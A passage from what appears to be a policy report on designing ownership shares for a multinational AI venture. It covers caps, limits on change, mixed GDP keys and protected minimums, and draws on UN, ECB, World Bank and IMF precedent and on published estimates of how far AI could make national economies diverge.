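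The choice of recipients matters more when the other members grow at different rates. Suppose one of the three grows 10% a year instead of 3%. After ten years the leader would have 54% of GDP, this second member 23% and the two slow members 12% each. A 40% cap would then free 14 points. If the members split them in proportion to GDP, the second member would rise to 29% and each slow member to 15%. If only the slow members received them, each would hold 19%. A cap with a proportional rule therefore helps the runner-up most, and the members may not have meant to encourage that concentration.

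The UN has had a ceiling from the start. The United States paid 39.89% of the budget in 1946, and the ceiling has since fallen to 25% and then, in 2001, to 22%. Only the United States benefited from it. According to the committee's 2017 figures, the ceiling shifted 12.3 percentage points of the budget to other countries in the 2004–2006 scale, when the American share of world income was high, and 3.9 points in 2016–2018.

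Other members resented paying for the difference. When the United States wanted the ceiling lowered to 20% in 1997, Togo's delegate told the budget committee that the poor would be subsidising the rich (United Nations, 1997). Singapore's delegate pointed out that the United States would have paid more than 26% if the scale had strictly followed national income. She rejected the argument that the UN should avoid depending on one country, saying that a 20% ceiling would still leave it dependent on one or two large economies.

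She also asked whether the ceiling would go back up if the United States got its reduction and still did not pay. Later events suggest she was right to worry. The UN ended 2025 with record arrears of $1.6 billion, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* notes that the Secretary-General has blamed budget shortfalls since at least 2019 on late or missing payments, particularly from the United States.

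The UN's ceiling on contributions is weak evidence that a leading country would accept a cap on ownership. The United States campaigned for a lower ceiling because it would pay less and lose no votes. In a venture, the leading country would have the most to lose from a cap.

The leader might still value one advantage of the UN's version, a limit on what it pays. If capital calls follow the capped shares, the leader pays 40% of each call although it has 61% of the members' GDP. Each slow member has 13% of GDP and pays 20%, which is 2.3 times as much as the leader pays relative to the size of its economy. Members that want to own the percentage points freed by the cap have to be able to pay for them.

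A proposal now before the Committee on Contributions would limit that kind of burden by preventing any country's rate from exceeding its share of world income by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. Under that rule, each slow member would pay at most 16% of a call, and the leader would have to pay the remaining 53%. The leader would hardly agree to pay 53% of the cost for 40% of the shares unless it received something else, such as a site for the data centres.

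### Limiting each change

Members could instead limit how far a share may move at each recalculation. If shares are reviewed every five years and none may rise or fall by more than a tenth of its current size, the leader could rise from 25% to 27.5% at the first review and to 30.25% at the second. It would need at least eight reviews, or 40 years, to pass half.

The UN used a stricter version, called the scheme of limits, from 1986. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (1985) sets out its terms in eight brackets. In each three-year scale, the rate of a country paying more than 5% of the budget could change by at most a twentieth or 0.75 percentage points, whichever was less. Smaller payers' rates could change by a larger proportion. The rate of a country paying between 0.05% and 0.24% could change by up to a fifth, but no more than 0.02 points. The committee had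 tightened the limits for countries paying less than 1% after members complained that the allowed increases were too high.

In the four-member example, the limit of 0.75 points would apply because it is lower than a twentieth of the leader's 25% share, which is 1.25 points. The leader would hold 27% after ten years and would need 48 reviews, or 144 years, to reach 61%. Terms this strict would make a recomputed key behave almost like a fixed one.

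In 1993 the General Assembly decided to remove the scheme because, the committee later said, it was complex and created distortions. Some of that complexity was there from the beginning. In 1985 the experts argued over whether to apply the limits before or after relief for indebted countries, because the order changed the result.

The distortions arise because the rates must add up to 100%. If a limit holds one country below the rate its income implies, other countries must pay more than theirs. The scheme limited decreases as well as increases, so it also slowed relief for a country whose economy had collapsed. Azerbaijan's delegate complained in 1997 that the UN had assessed the country as financially successful in 1992, when a fifth of its territory was occupied and it had more than a million refugees.

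The UN took almost as long to remove the limits as some countries had spent under them. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (1993) halved their effect for 1995–1997 and aimed to end it in the scale for 1998–2000. It also capped the extra points for developing countries that had benefited from the scheme at 15% of the effect of the phase-out. Oman still complained that its rate had doubled in the 1995–1997 scale while similar economies had faced no such increase. The United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (1997) records that the United States and Canada wanted the remaining limits removed at once in 1998, while Japan preferred equal steps until 2000. The effects were gone by the scale for 2001–2003. The committee advised against any scheme of limits in 2017 and again in 2024.

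An AI venture would face a worse version of this problem, because the changes that a strict limit blocks would accumulate. After ten years with a limit of one tenth per review, the leader would hold 30% of the venture but account for 61% of GDP. If the members then dropped the limit, the leader's share of the venture would double in one step. As the gap grew, the leader would gain more from removing the clause and the others would lose more.

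A limit could also hurt the poor members it was meant to protect. The country that grew from 5% to 12% of combined GDP over 20 years would hold only 7.3% of the venture after four reviews. Looser limits for small members, like those the UN used, would help. Each review could instead move every member's share halfway to its current share of GDP. The leader would then reach 47% after ten years, and the gap between its holding and its economic weight would stay much smaller. The IMF took up the idea again in 2026 with a principle against excessive change.

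### Averaging and older data

Members can slow the drift in shares without an explicit limit by calculating them from older data. The UN's scale of assessments for 2025–2027 uses national income from 2017 to 2022. The committee averages two scales, one based on all six years and the other on the last three.

If the tenth year of the four-member example fell in the middle of such a three-year scale, the leader would hold just under 40%. The effect is temporary. Ten years later the same method would give the leader 75%, because by then the data would include most of the years in which it had pulled ahead. Old data would also keep a former leader's share high for several years after its economy had stopped growing.

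UN members have argued about this trade-off for decades. The scale for 1986–1988 used ten years of income, and the proposals that members considered in 1997 ranged from three years to nine. Some countries wanted a long period for stability, while others wanted a short one so that rates would reflect what each country could currently afford. The present mix of three- and six-year periods was a compromise. Newer figures are also less reliable. The committee found that GDP estimates changed by 4.6% on average in the year after first publication.

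Canada and the United States both proposed in 1997 that the UN update the scale automatically every year. Supporters still argue that this would help countries hit by war or disaster and replace occasional jumps with smaller steps. Many members of the committee object that the General Assembly would have to approve a new scale every year and that governments could no longer predict their dues. A venture with a self-executing rule would not need annual approval, but unpredictability would be a more serious problem because the leader's GDP share rises by almost four percentage points a year at its fastest.

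### Changing the formula

A mixed key recomputes only part of each share. If half of every share is fixed and half follows GDP, the leader's share after ten years is half of 25% plus half of 61%, or 43%. It could never exceed 62.5%, however large the leader's economy grew. To keep it below half permanently, the members would have to fix two thirds of each share.

This clause has no thresholds to argue about and doesn't let a sudden change build up, but it is less favorable to a country that catches up. The poor member that grew to 12% of combined GDP would hold 8.5% after 20 years, which is still more than the 5% it would have under a fixed key.

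Compression, or raising GDP to a power below 1, slows the drift in shares. If all members start at the same size, a square root (an exponent of 0.5) doubles the time drift takes, so the leader reaches 61% after 20 years instead of 10. The IMF's exponent of 0.95 would delay reaching 61% by only about six months.

Strong compression also has a large effect on founding shares when members differ in size. Under the square root, a country with 25 times the GDP of another would receive only five times its share. Compression also rewards division, since a bloc of 27 equal economies would count 5.2 times as much if its states joined separately as it would as one member. The founders would therefore need to decide who counts as a member before they chose the exponent.

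Population weighting limits concentration because AI is likely to change a country's GDP much faster than its population. Suppose GDP and population count equally, and the leader has 25% of the members' GDP and 4% of their population, which is about the American share of the world's people. Its share of the venture starts at 14.5% and reaches 32% after ten years. It could never exceed 52%, even if the leader had nearly all the GDP.

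But a leader with that population would have only a small share of the venture from the first day. MacAskill thinks the United States would want 52%, more than three times the 14.5% that this key would give it. If the venture were open to every state, China and India, each with more than a sixth of the world's people, would each get more than eight percentage points from the half of the key based on population. American negotiators might find this key harder to accept than a cap, which wouldn't reduce the leader's share until it binds.

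### Protected minimums

A minimum share helps members whose shares would otherwise drift into insignificance. In the UN's scale, a minimum instead burdens the smallest contributors, because it sets the least a member can be billed. In 1997 Mozambique's delegate called the old minimum of 0.01% an unacceptable surcharge on developing countries, and the General Assembly cut it to 0.001% from 1998. In 2017 each country at the minimum was billed $25,223.

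Small guaranteed minimums take little ownership from other members. If 150 states each had a guaranteed 0.05%, the guarantee could reduce the other members' combined share by at most 7.5 percentage points, and by less if some of the 150 qualified for more by formula. The World Bank also protects its small, poor members from losing votes.

Larger minimums act as a cap on the leader's share. Suppose each slow member in the example were guaranteed half its founding share, or 12.5%. The clause would have no effect in the tenth year, when each still has 13% of GDP. After 20 years each would have only 4% of GDP, and the three guarantees together would limit the leader to 62.5%. A guarantee of 20% each would cap the leader at 40%.

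New members complicate any such promise, because the guarantees cannot add up to more than 100%. The founders could let all minimums shrink proportionally when a country joins. If they reserve the guarantee for poor states, they should also avoid a sharp cut-off. At the UN, a country that rises above the average income per person loses its deduction and starts paying for other countries' relief. The committee found in 2017 that 22 countries had crossed that line, in one direction or the other, over four scale periods. One country's rate rose by 300% when it moved up, although growth as well as the rule may have contributed. A venture could avoid such jumps by reducing extra shares gradually as a country grows richer.

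### Separate limits on votes and profit

The members could cap votes, as Intelsat did at 40%, and let profit shares follow GDP. The leader in the example would then receive 61% of the profit after ten years but cast only 40% of the votes, with 20% for each of the others. It would need one partner for a simple majority and two for a two-thirds majority, and could still block any decision that required two thirds. Without the cap, it would have a simple majority alone and need one partner for two thirds.

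This might be the easiest limit for a leader to accept, because it doesn't directly reduce the leader's profit. But it helps the slow members' income only by stopping the leader from using its votes to bring sites and contracts home.

Capping profit while leaving votes uncapped would be more dangerous. If the leader had 61% of the votes but its share of profit was capped at 25%, it could vote to sell the venture's services cheaply to companies on its own territory. Each $100 of profit given away would cost the leader $25 in dividends and bring its companies $100, a net gain of $75. With 61% of the profit, the gain would be only $39. A smaller share of profit makes it more tempting to take money out in other ways, so a cap on the leader's profit needs an equally strict cap on its votes.

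### Payouts that rise with profit

Members could also make the division depend on how much the venture earns. Ordinary profit would follow the GDP key, and anything above an agreed threshold would go to the members in equal parts. With a threshold of 100 a year, the leader in the tenth year would receive these shares:

| Yearly profit | Leader receives | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
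| 200 | 86 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 286 | 29% |

The clause costs the leader nothing if AI turns out to be only modestly profitable. It provides the most protection when profits are enormous, which is when the insurance argument for fixed shares is strongest.

The idea resembles the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profit if it ever earned an extreme amount, such as more than 1% of the world's output. The promise would have a low expected cost because such profits seemed unlikely, and the company would make it before knowing whether it would earn them.

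OpenAI's cap on investor returns shows how fragile such a promise can be. In 2019 the company limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to the nonprofit that controlled it. It dropped the limit in its October 2025 restructuring, long before profits had come near it, so the limit never cost investors anything. The nonprofit instead received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, a package that may turn out to be worth a great deal.

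A venture owned by states would have the same weakness if its members could easily change the threshold. They would also need to define profit carefully, because a leader with a majority could keep profit just under 100 by raising spending in its own territory or cutting prices for its own users.

### What the leader gives up, and who can change the clause

A cap's cost to the leader depends heavily on the transfer price. In the venture worth 10,000, the 40% cap stops the leader from acquiring 21 points worth about 2,060. If the leader would have paid that price for the shares, it keeps the cash and loses only influence and the future profit on them. If it could have bought them at founding value for 21, the cap costs it almost 2,040. Leaders should therefore find limits easier to accept when members have already agreed to trade at current value.

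The cap affects incomes less than it affects control. If profit is a fifth of all income, the capped leader still receives 56% of the members' combined income after ten years. The other three are about 10% better off than under the plain GDP key, compared with 18% under fixed equal shares.

A member might accept these limits at founding because it does not expect to become the leader, or because the other members will not join without them. It may also think it is unlikely to reach a cap set well above its founding share. This last reason does not apply to a member that starts with a majority. A 40% cap would cut the American share in MacAskill's plan on the first day, so the United States would be more likely to accept a cap at 52% or slightly above. Such a cap would limit further growth in the American share while allowing the United States to keep its majority.

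The members also have to protect the clause from repeal once it binds, and weighted voting can weaken that protection every year, even if the threshold for changing the treaty starts out very high. Suppose votes follow GDP without a cap, and changing the treaty requires 85% of them. In the tenth year, the leader would need two of the three slow members to agree. In the twentieth, it would have 88% of the votes and could rewrite the treaty alone.

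Giving each member an equal vote on amendments would solve this, as would applying the 40% cap to those votes. The strongest protection would be to require the consent of every member whose share an amendment would reduce. But this would also let a single country block changes to an outdated clause, and if the leader had grown strong enough to leave, the others might have to choose between changing the clause and losing the leader.

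Where a limit is written also matters. The UN's 22% ceiling is in a resolution, and the General Assembly has to set it again with each new scale. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has a 25% ceiling in its constitution. In 2001 its members applied the UN's lower 22% ceiling to the next budget by an ordinary decision, without amending the constitution. An AI venture could likewise put a cap in its treaty that members can lower by an ordinary vote but raise only by amending the treaty.

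## How far economies may diverge and whether GDP would show it

Caps and mixed keys are worth negotiating only if AI makes the members' economies diverge widely. Published estimates range from almost no change to a world in which one country produces nearly everything. They rest on very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and the growth figures available in late 2026 do not yet show which are right.

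### Growth that feeds on size

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that national economies could diverge to an extreme degree. In today's economy, extra output can pay for new machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend its output on artificial workers, whose output would pay for still more. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

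He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's GDP at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is the same constant for every country. The equation implies a growth rate of *k* times current GDP, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.0005, two countries with GDPs of 60 and 40 start out growing at 3% and 2% a year.

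| Year | Larger country's GDP | Smaller country's GDP | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A few months later the formula gives the larger country an infinite GDP, so it can describe only a period of acceleration before the economy runs into physical limits. Most of the shift comes late in that period, with the larger country gaining 9 percentage points in the first 20 years and 29 in the next 13. A key recalculated every five years from older data, as the ECB's is, would miss much of the final surge.

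In the four-member example, the leader pulls ahead because AI benefits its economy more, whereas under Davidson's equation four members of exactly equal size would stay equal.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade extensively grow together like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves as an economy three times its size and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world through size alone.

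Davidson thinks the leading AI country could get there. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but the estimate makes sense if the American economy grows eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, which would bring its share to 8 ÷ (8 + 3), or 73%. At the growth rates in the four-member example, this would take about 14 years. Britain's rise took generations, so it is better evidence of how large such a shift can be than of how fast it might happen.

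The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could outgrow the rest of the world as a bloc. A GDP key would change the venture's shares only if its members grew at different rates. If allied founders traded freely and all used the venture's AI, they could far outgrow outsiders while their own shares changed little. Weaker members might still worry about being left behind later. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of GDP, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A bloc of countries could split in the same way unless a shared ideology or a credible commitment held it together.

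Supply chains are another obstacle, because no country makes everything an advanced economy needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company knows about chipmaking equipment. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It could also loosen its ties gradually, or get better terms by threatening to leave.

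Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Selling a product abroad lets foreign engineers take it apart, and even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model gave rivals useful clues about how to reproduce it. AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to work abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company might earn the most by using its AI to teach German workers to build robots with German machines, and those robots would be in Germany.

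Other countries might not copy fast enough to keep up if only the leader had very capable AI. Their engineers would still need months to understand a new product, and by then the leader could have replaced it several times. These countries could copy faster if they could buy nearly equal AI, so much depends on whether the leader lets them.

Governments have started to restrict such sales. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that Anthropic's first list of approved users for its Claude Mythos model, in April 2026, included no company or government outside the United States. Washington then opposed wider access, and later used export controls to temporarily cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5. A few American companies had a head start of about two months. Leicht argues that a permanent lag of this length could compound as models become more useful. Countries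 without frontier AI might keep getting richer and still lose most of their relative economic weight, which is what a GDP key measures.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls. A country could also make its lead permanent by using it to claim resources that nobody yet owns, above all the sun's energy in space.

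### When an early lead lasts

A model from RAND, an American research organisation, includes both the spread of technology and the forces that work against it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows a leading bloc and a trailing one for 20 years. The blocs can differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Leaving out the hardware and any initial advantage, the core of the model is:

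yearly change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap

yearly change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

The two λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. A value of −0.14 means that copying and catch-up investment would halve the gap in five years. β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much having better AI encourages wider use. Even if both λ terms are negative, so that each gap would shrink on its own, the gaps grow whenever β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z. With both λ terms at −0.14, values of 0.15 for β and ρ are enough.

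Hardware shortages slow the leading bloc, because it can use only as much AI as it has chips to run. But it can spend its higher income on more chips, learn from using them and raise its income again. Sytsma finds that this loop can keep a trailing bloc behind even without self-improving AI.

Self-improving AI enters the model as a positive λₓ, which makes a quality gap widen by itself. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameter values. In 21% of the runs, the blocs converged. In 51%, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the blocs diverged slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

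The range of values chosen for λₓ largely determines these percentages, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws were positive, and every positive value makes the gap unstable. Roughly 78% of runs with a positive λₓ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from assumptions about how much AI could speed up software research and how much of that speed-up rivals would fail to copy. The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and leaves out alliances.

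Sytsma's result on delayed action matters for members that hope to renegotiate their shares later. In this test, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then imposed strong controls on the leader's technology and hardware. The controls prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93% without it.

### Much smaller gaps in the IMF and BIS studies

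Economists who model AI as a tool for today's workers get far smaller differences. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) used an IMF model of the world economy with several regions and three broad sectors. They assumed that AI would raise American productivity by either 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. They adjusted these figures for other regions based on the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect and on how prepared countries were to use AI, judging by their infrastructure, skills, innovation and laws. In industries such as farming and manufacturing, that share was 43% in the United States and 17% in low-income countries.

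| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies (outside the EU and Switzerland) | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The gain from AI in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, and restrictions on access to AI would widen the gap. If poorer countries other than China could get only half the productivity benefit, the American gain would be over three times that of low-income countries. Even these gains would leave the ranking of economies almost unchanged because they are small.

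The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has looked for early effects of AI in actual growth figures. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) compared 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. They found that industries suited to AI, such as finance and education, grew faster than others in countries that were better prepared for it. A typical increase in preparedness was associated with about two percentage points more growth in a highly exposed industry than in a barely exposed one.

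The researchers then used each country's mix of industries to estimate the effect of the same step on its whole economy. The gain was 0.6 percentage points larger in advanced economies than in Cambodia, the country with the smallest effect, and 0.4 points larger in emerging ones. Luxembourg and Hong Kong had the largest gains because of their large financial sectors. These predictions rest on data from a single year, when few companies had used generative AI for long. The researchers also assumed that AI suits each industry as well in every country as it does in the United States. Finance or education may have grown fast in well-prepared countries that year for reasons other than AI.

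We can compare these results with those from Davidson and RAND using a member that starts with 25% of the members' combined GDP and grows *g* times as much as the rest. Its new share is *g* ÷ (*g* + 3).

| Estimate | *g* | Member's new share |
|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, United States in the high case, ten years | 1.015 | 25.3% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues, a gap of 0.2 points a year kept up for ten years | 1.02 | 25.4% |
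| Sytsma, average of the slowly diverging runs, 20 years | 1.3 | 30% |
| Four-member example, ten years | 4.6 | 61% |
| Davidson, comparison with Britain | 8 | 73% |
| Sytsma, hundredfold gap, 20 years | 100 | 97% |

If the first two rows are right, a GDP key and a fixed key would give almost the same shares for a decade. Germany's share of the ECB's capital rose by as much as that difference in the 2024 adjustment alone. The large numbers lower in the table all come from cases in which growth leads to faster growth or one economy grows much faster than the others.

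The studies mainly disagree about whether a country will be able to buy labour in the form of AI. In the IMF model, AI makes workers a few per cent more productive, and the gain then levels off. Davidson and Sytsma assume that AI replaces workers altogether. The IMF approach has better data, but the data describe jobs that people do now with help from AI. Founders who think AI will soon do most work by itself should give the IMF's numbers little weight beyond the next few years.

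### What AI has added so far

AI's effect on American GDP was still small in late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brought the total to about 0.6%. Any gains from more productive workers would add to this, but Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

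Furman's earlier calculation gave a very different impression. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that American growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation only left out the investment. His later estimate also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that the boom causes, which hold back other spending such as housebuilding. The later estimate may err in the other direction, since Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses.

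Productivity figures also show little effect from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that companies were adopting AI quickly but that most used it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that labour productivity rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder rose by 0.07%.

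Large divergence could still come later. In the example based on Davidson's equation, the larger country's share rises by only three points in the first ten years. But the figures mean that founders who signed in 2026 would be choosing a key before AI had visibly changed the relative sizes of their economies, which is when the insurance argument for fixed shares is strongest. The figures also point to a measurement problem, because when an American company buys foreign chips, the purchase adds to GDP in the country that makes them. Part of the AI boom therefore already appears in other countries' accounts.

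### Ireland and the location of profit

GDP can also rise in a country that has gained very little. Ireland's share of the ECB's capital rose 29% in the 2024 adjustment, from 1.38% to 1.78%. The ECB did not break this increase down by cause, but its formula gives equal weight to population and GDP, which allows a rough estimate.

Ireland has about 1.1% of the European Union's people, and its population grew about 5% faster than the Union's between the two sets of data. That would have added only 0.03 percentage points to its key. Nearly all of the remaining 0.37 points must have come from GDP. Irish GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. The previous key used GDP from the five years to 2015, so it included the higher level in only one year, while the new key uses 2016 to 2020 and includes it in all five. That difference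 alone accounts for about 0.2 points, or half of Ireland's increase. Multinationals expanded further in Ireland after 2015, so their full contribution was probably larger, although some of that later growth involved real factories and jobs.

The effect comes from the way statisticians treat ownership. If an American company transfers a patent to its Irish subsidiary, income from the patent becomes Irish output even if the inventors, factories and customers are all elsewhere. An Irish subsidiary can also own goods that a contractor makes for it in another country, and their sale counts as an Irish export. These sums are large enough to affect trade and capital stock figures for the whole euro area, according to the ECB paper *Intangible assets of multinational enterprises in Ireland*.

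GNI corrects only part of this. Suppose the Irish subsidiary earns 100 from software that loses 60 in value during the year. The profit after depreciation is 40, and it belongs to the American parent. GDP rises by 100. GNI excludes the 40 but still rises by 60, because it counts income before depreciation. Ireland's statistics office therefore publishes a third measure, modified gross national income or GNI*. It also subtracts the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property, so it would not rise in this example. GNI* further excludes the depreciation of leased aircraft and the profits of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland.

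GDP and GNI* can even move in opposite directions. Adalet McGowan, writing for the OECD, notes that Irish GDP fell sharply in 2023 while GNI* grew by 5%. Contract manufacturing had fallen and some large multinationals had restructured. A GDP key based on that year would have penalised Ireland even though its domestic economy was growing well.

### AI companies that can choose where to book income

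An AI company could move its profits even more easily than a drug company, because its most valuable assets are code and model weights. Suppose an American company sells $100 of AI services to a customer in Germany. Its Irish subsidiary owns the model and pays a Norwegian data centre $30 to run it. The sale then adds $30 to Norway's GDP and $70 to Ireland's. The United States may have supplied the researchers and the capital, but the sale adds nothing to its GDP. Most of the Irish profit would still count towards American GNI.

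A country's GNI can also leave out its residents' share of foreign companies' profits. If a company keeps its profit instead of paying dividends, national accountants usually treat it as income of the parent company's home country. Foreign investors with small holdings may together own half the stock, but none of the retained profit appears in their countries' GNI. This could matter for AI companies, which have reason to reinvest whatever they earn.

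The choice between GDP and GNI would become more contentious if AI spread in the way Davidson expects. Robots in German factories would raise German GDP even if American companies took most of the profit. Using GDP would shift shares toward Germany, while using GNI would shift them toward the United States. The country that leads in building AI might not be the one whose GDP grows fastest.

A state could also attract profits for the purpose of increasing its share. When a company moves $1 of recorded output from one member to another, the second member's yearly dividend rises by:

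venture's yearly profit ÷ members' combined GDP

In the four-member example, the venture's profit equals a quarter of domestic output. A member that attracted $100 of relocated profit would gain $25 a year in dividends, at the expense of the member that lost it, even if the new host didn't tax the AI company. If the venture's profit were 1% of GDP, the gain would be only $1, so the incentive to attract profit grows as the venture's profit rises relative to GDP. Making members buy their extra shares at current value would remove most of this incentive.

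### A falling dollar in a growing economy

Currency movements can also obscure a leader's gains. When a country becomes more productive, its currency usually rises in real terms, meaning that its prices rise relative to other countries' when converted into one currency. Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect. Exporting factories that become more productive can pay higher wages. Hairdressers and schools have to match those wages to keep their staff, but they have not become more productive, so they raise their prices. The country's GDP at market exchange rates then grows through both higher output and higher prices.

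AI could reverse the price effect. Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity more in services that countries mostly do not export, such as health care and education, than in farming or manufacturing. Those services become relatively cheaper. Exporters still have to pay the higher wages that spread through the economy, so the currency has to fall for them to stay competitive. In their model, the dollar and other rich countries' currencies depreciate modestly, with the largest falls against poorer countries' currencies.

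Even a small depreciation could outweigh the change in GDP shares that the same model predicts. In the high case, the American economy grows about 1.5% more than the rest of the world over ten years. A fall of about 1.5% in the dollar's real value would cancel that gain in a key based on market rates, even though Americans would be producing more. PPP rates would capture more of the extra output because they adjust for the fall in American prices. A country leading in AI would then have reason to prefer PPP, which has traditionally favoured poorer countries.

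The result depends on where AI raises productivity. If it mainly improved robots and chip factories, exporters would gain most and the usual effect could return. The IMF model also has no foreign ownership of companies, so it leaves out the profits that American AI companies earn abroad. Foreign investors buying shares in those companies would need dollars, which could push the dollar up.

### How members could influence the number

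Governments can influence a GDP key without falsifying data, by changing tax rules to attract intellectual property or by supporting their currency during the base period. If a member kept its currency 10% too high throughout the base period, its recorded GDP at market rates would also be 10% too high. If the data were averaged over several years, the member would have to support its currency for longer, probably at greater expense. Statisticians also have to estimate activity that nobody reports, such as informal work, and a government that controls its statistics office could press for high estimates.

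A member has less reason to overstate its GDP if the same figure also determines what it pays, because a higher GDP would then bring larger capital calls along with the larger share. This deterrent is strongest while the venture is raising money, and much weaker once it is paying large dividends and asking members for little. If separate figures determined payments and profit shares, each member would want a low figure for payments and a high one for profit.

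The members could all agree to use something like GNI*. No member would want to make the correction alone, because it would lose shares to the others. But Ireland designed GNI* for its own circumstances, and each member would argue for adjustments that helped it. A simpler rule might separate out the profits of large AI companies and assign them to countries according to where the companies have staff, data centres and sales. Companies can move staff and data centres too, but doing so costs much more than moving a patent.

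If shares were based on contributions, members would dispute the value of what each put in, particularly if they could contribute computing capacity instead of cash. Suppose a member contributes chips that cost it $10 billion, and all other contributions total $90 billion. If the chips were valued at their original cost, the member would own 10% of the venture. If newer chips could do the same work for $4 billion, valuing the contribution at replacement cost would reduce that share to 4 ÷ 94, or 4.3%. Using original cost would therefore give members an incentive to contribute their oldest equipment.

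Neither method is always right. Sytsma notes that AI hardware may lose value rapidly, but prices can rise in a shortage. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had made memory chips more expensive. Early buyers would then want the venture to use market prices.

Errors in appraising members' contributions could be very large. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. If a member contributed equipment worth a tenth of that total, an appraisal 30% too high would credit it with about $300 billion it had not provided.

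The venture could instead credit members each year for the computing time they deliver, at the going rental price. Old chips would then earn less as better ones appeared, and a member that withdrew its data centre would stop earning new shares. But a few American companies own much of the world's AI computing capacity, so the venture would also need to protect the rental price from their influence. It could ask for sealed bids from suppliers in several countries, and credit no member more per unit of computing than the lowest bid that met its security rules.

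## Whether promised recalculations take place at the World Bank and the IMF

Ownership might not change even if members settled every dispute about measurement. The World Bank and the IMF both use a formula to calculate what each member's share should be, and both must review the actual shares at least every five years. But neither has agreed to change members' relative shares since 2018.

### The World Bank's formula and its reviews

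The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the World Bank's main lending arm, has 189 member countries. In 2016 they agreed on a benchmark called the Dynamic Formula:

calculated share = 80% × share of GDP + 20% × share of contributions to IDA

The World Bank's formula gives GDP a weight of 80% and contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for its poorest members, a weight of 20%. It blends GDP at market rates and at PPP in the same 60:40 ratio as the IMF's formula. Within the IDA part, contributions to the last three fundraising rounds count for four fifths and earlier ones for the rest. A country with 10% of GDP and 5% of IDA contributions would therefore get a 9% share before compression.

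Members argued about what counts as a contribution. Vestergaard and Wade recount that developing countries wanted credit for the interest they had paid on the Bank's loans, which would have raised the shares of the big borrowers, but most shareholders refused. An AI venture's customers might similarly want credit for the fees they had paid.

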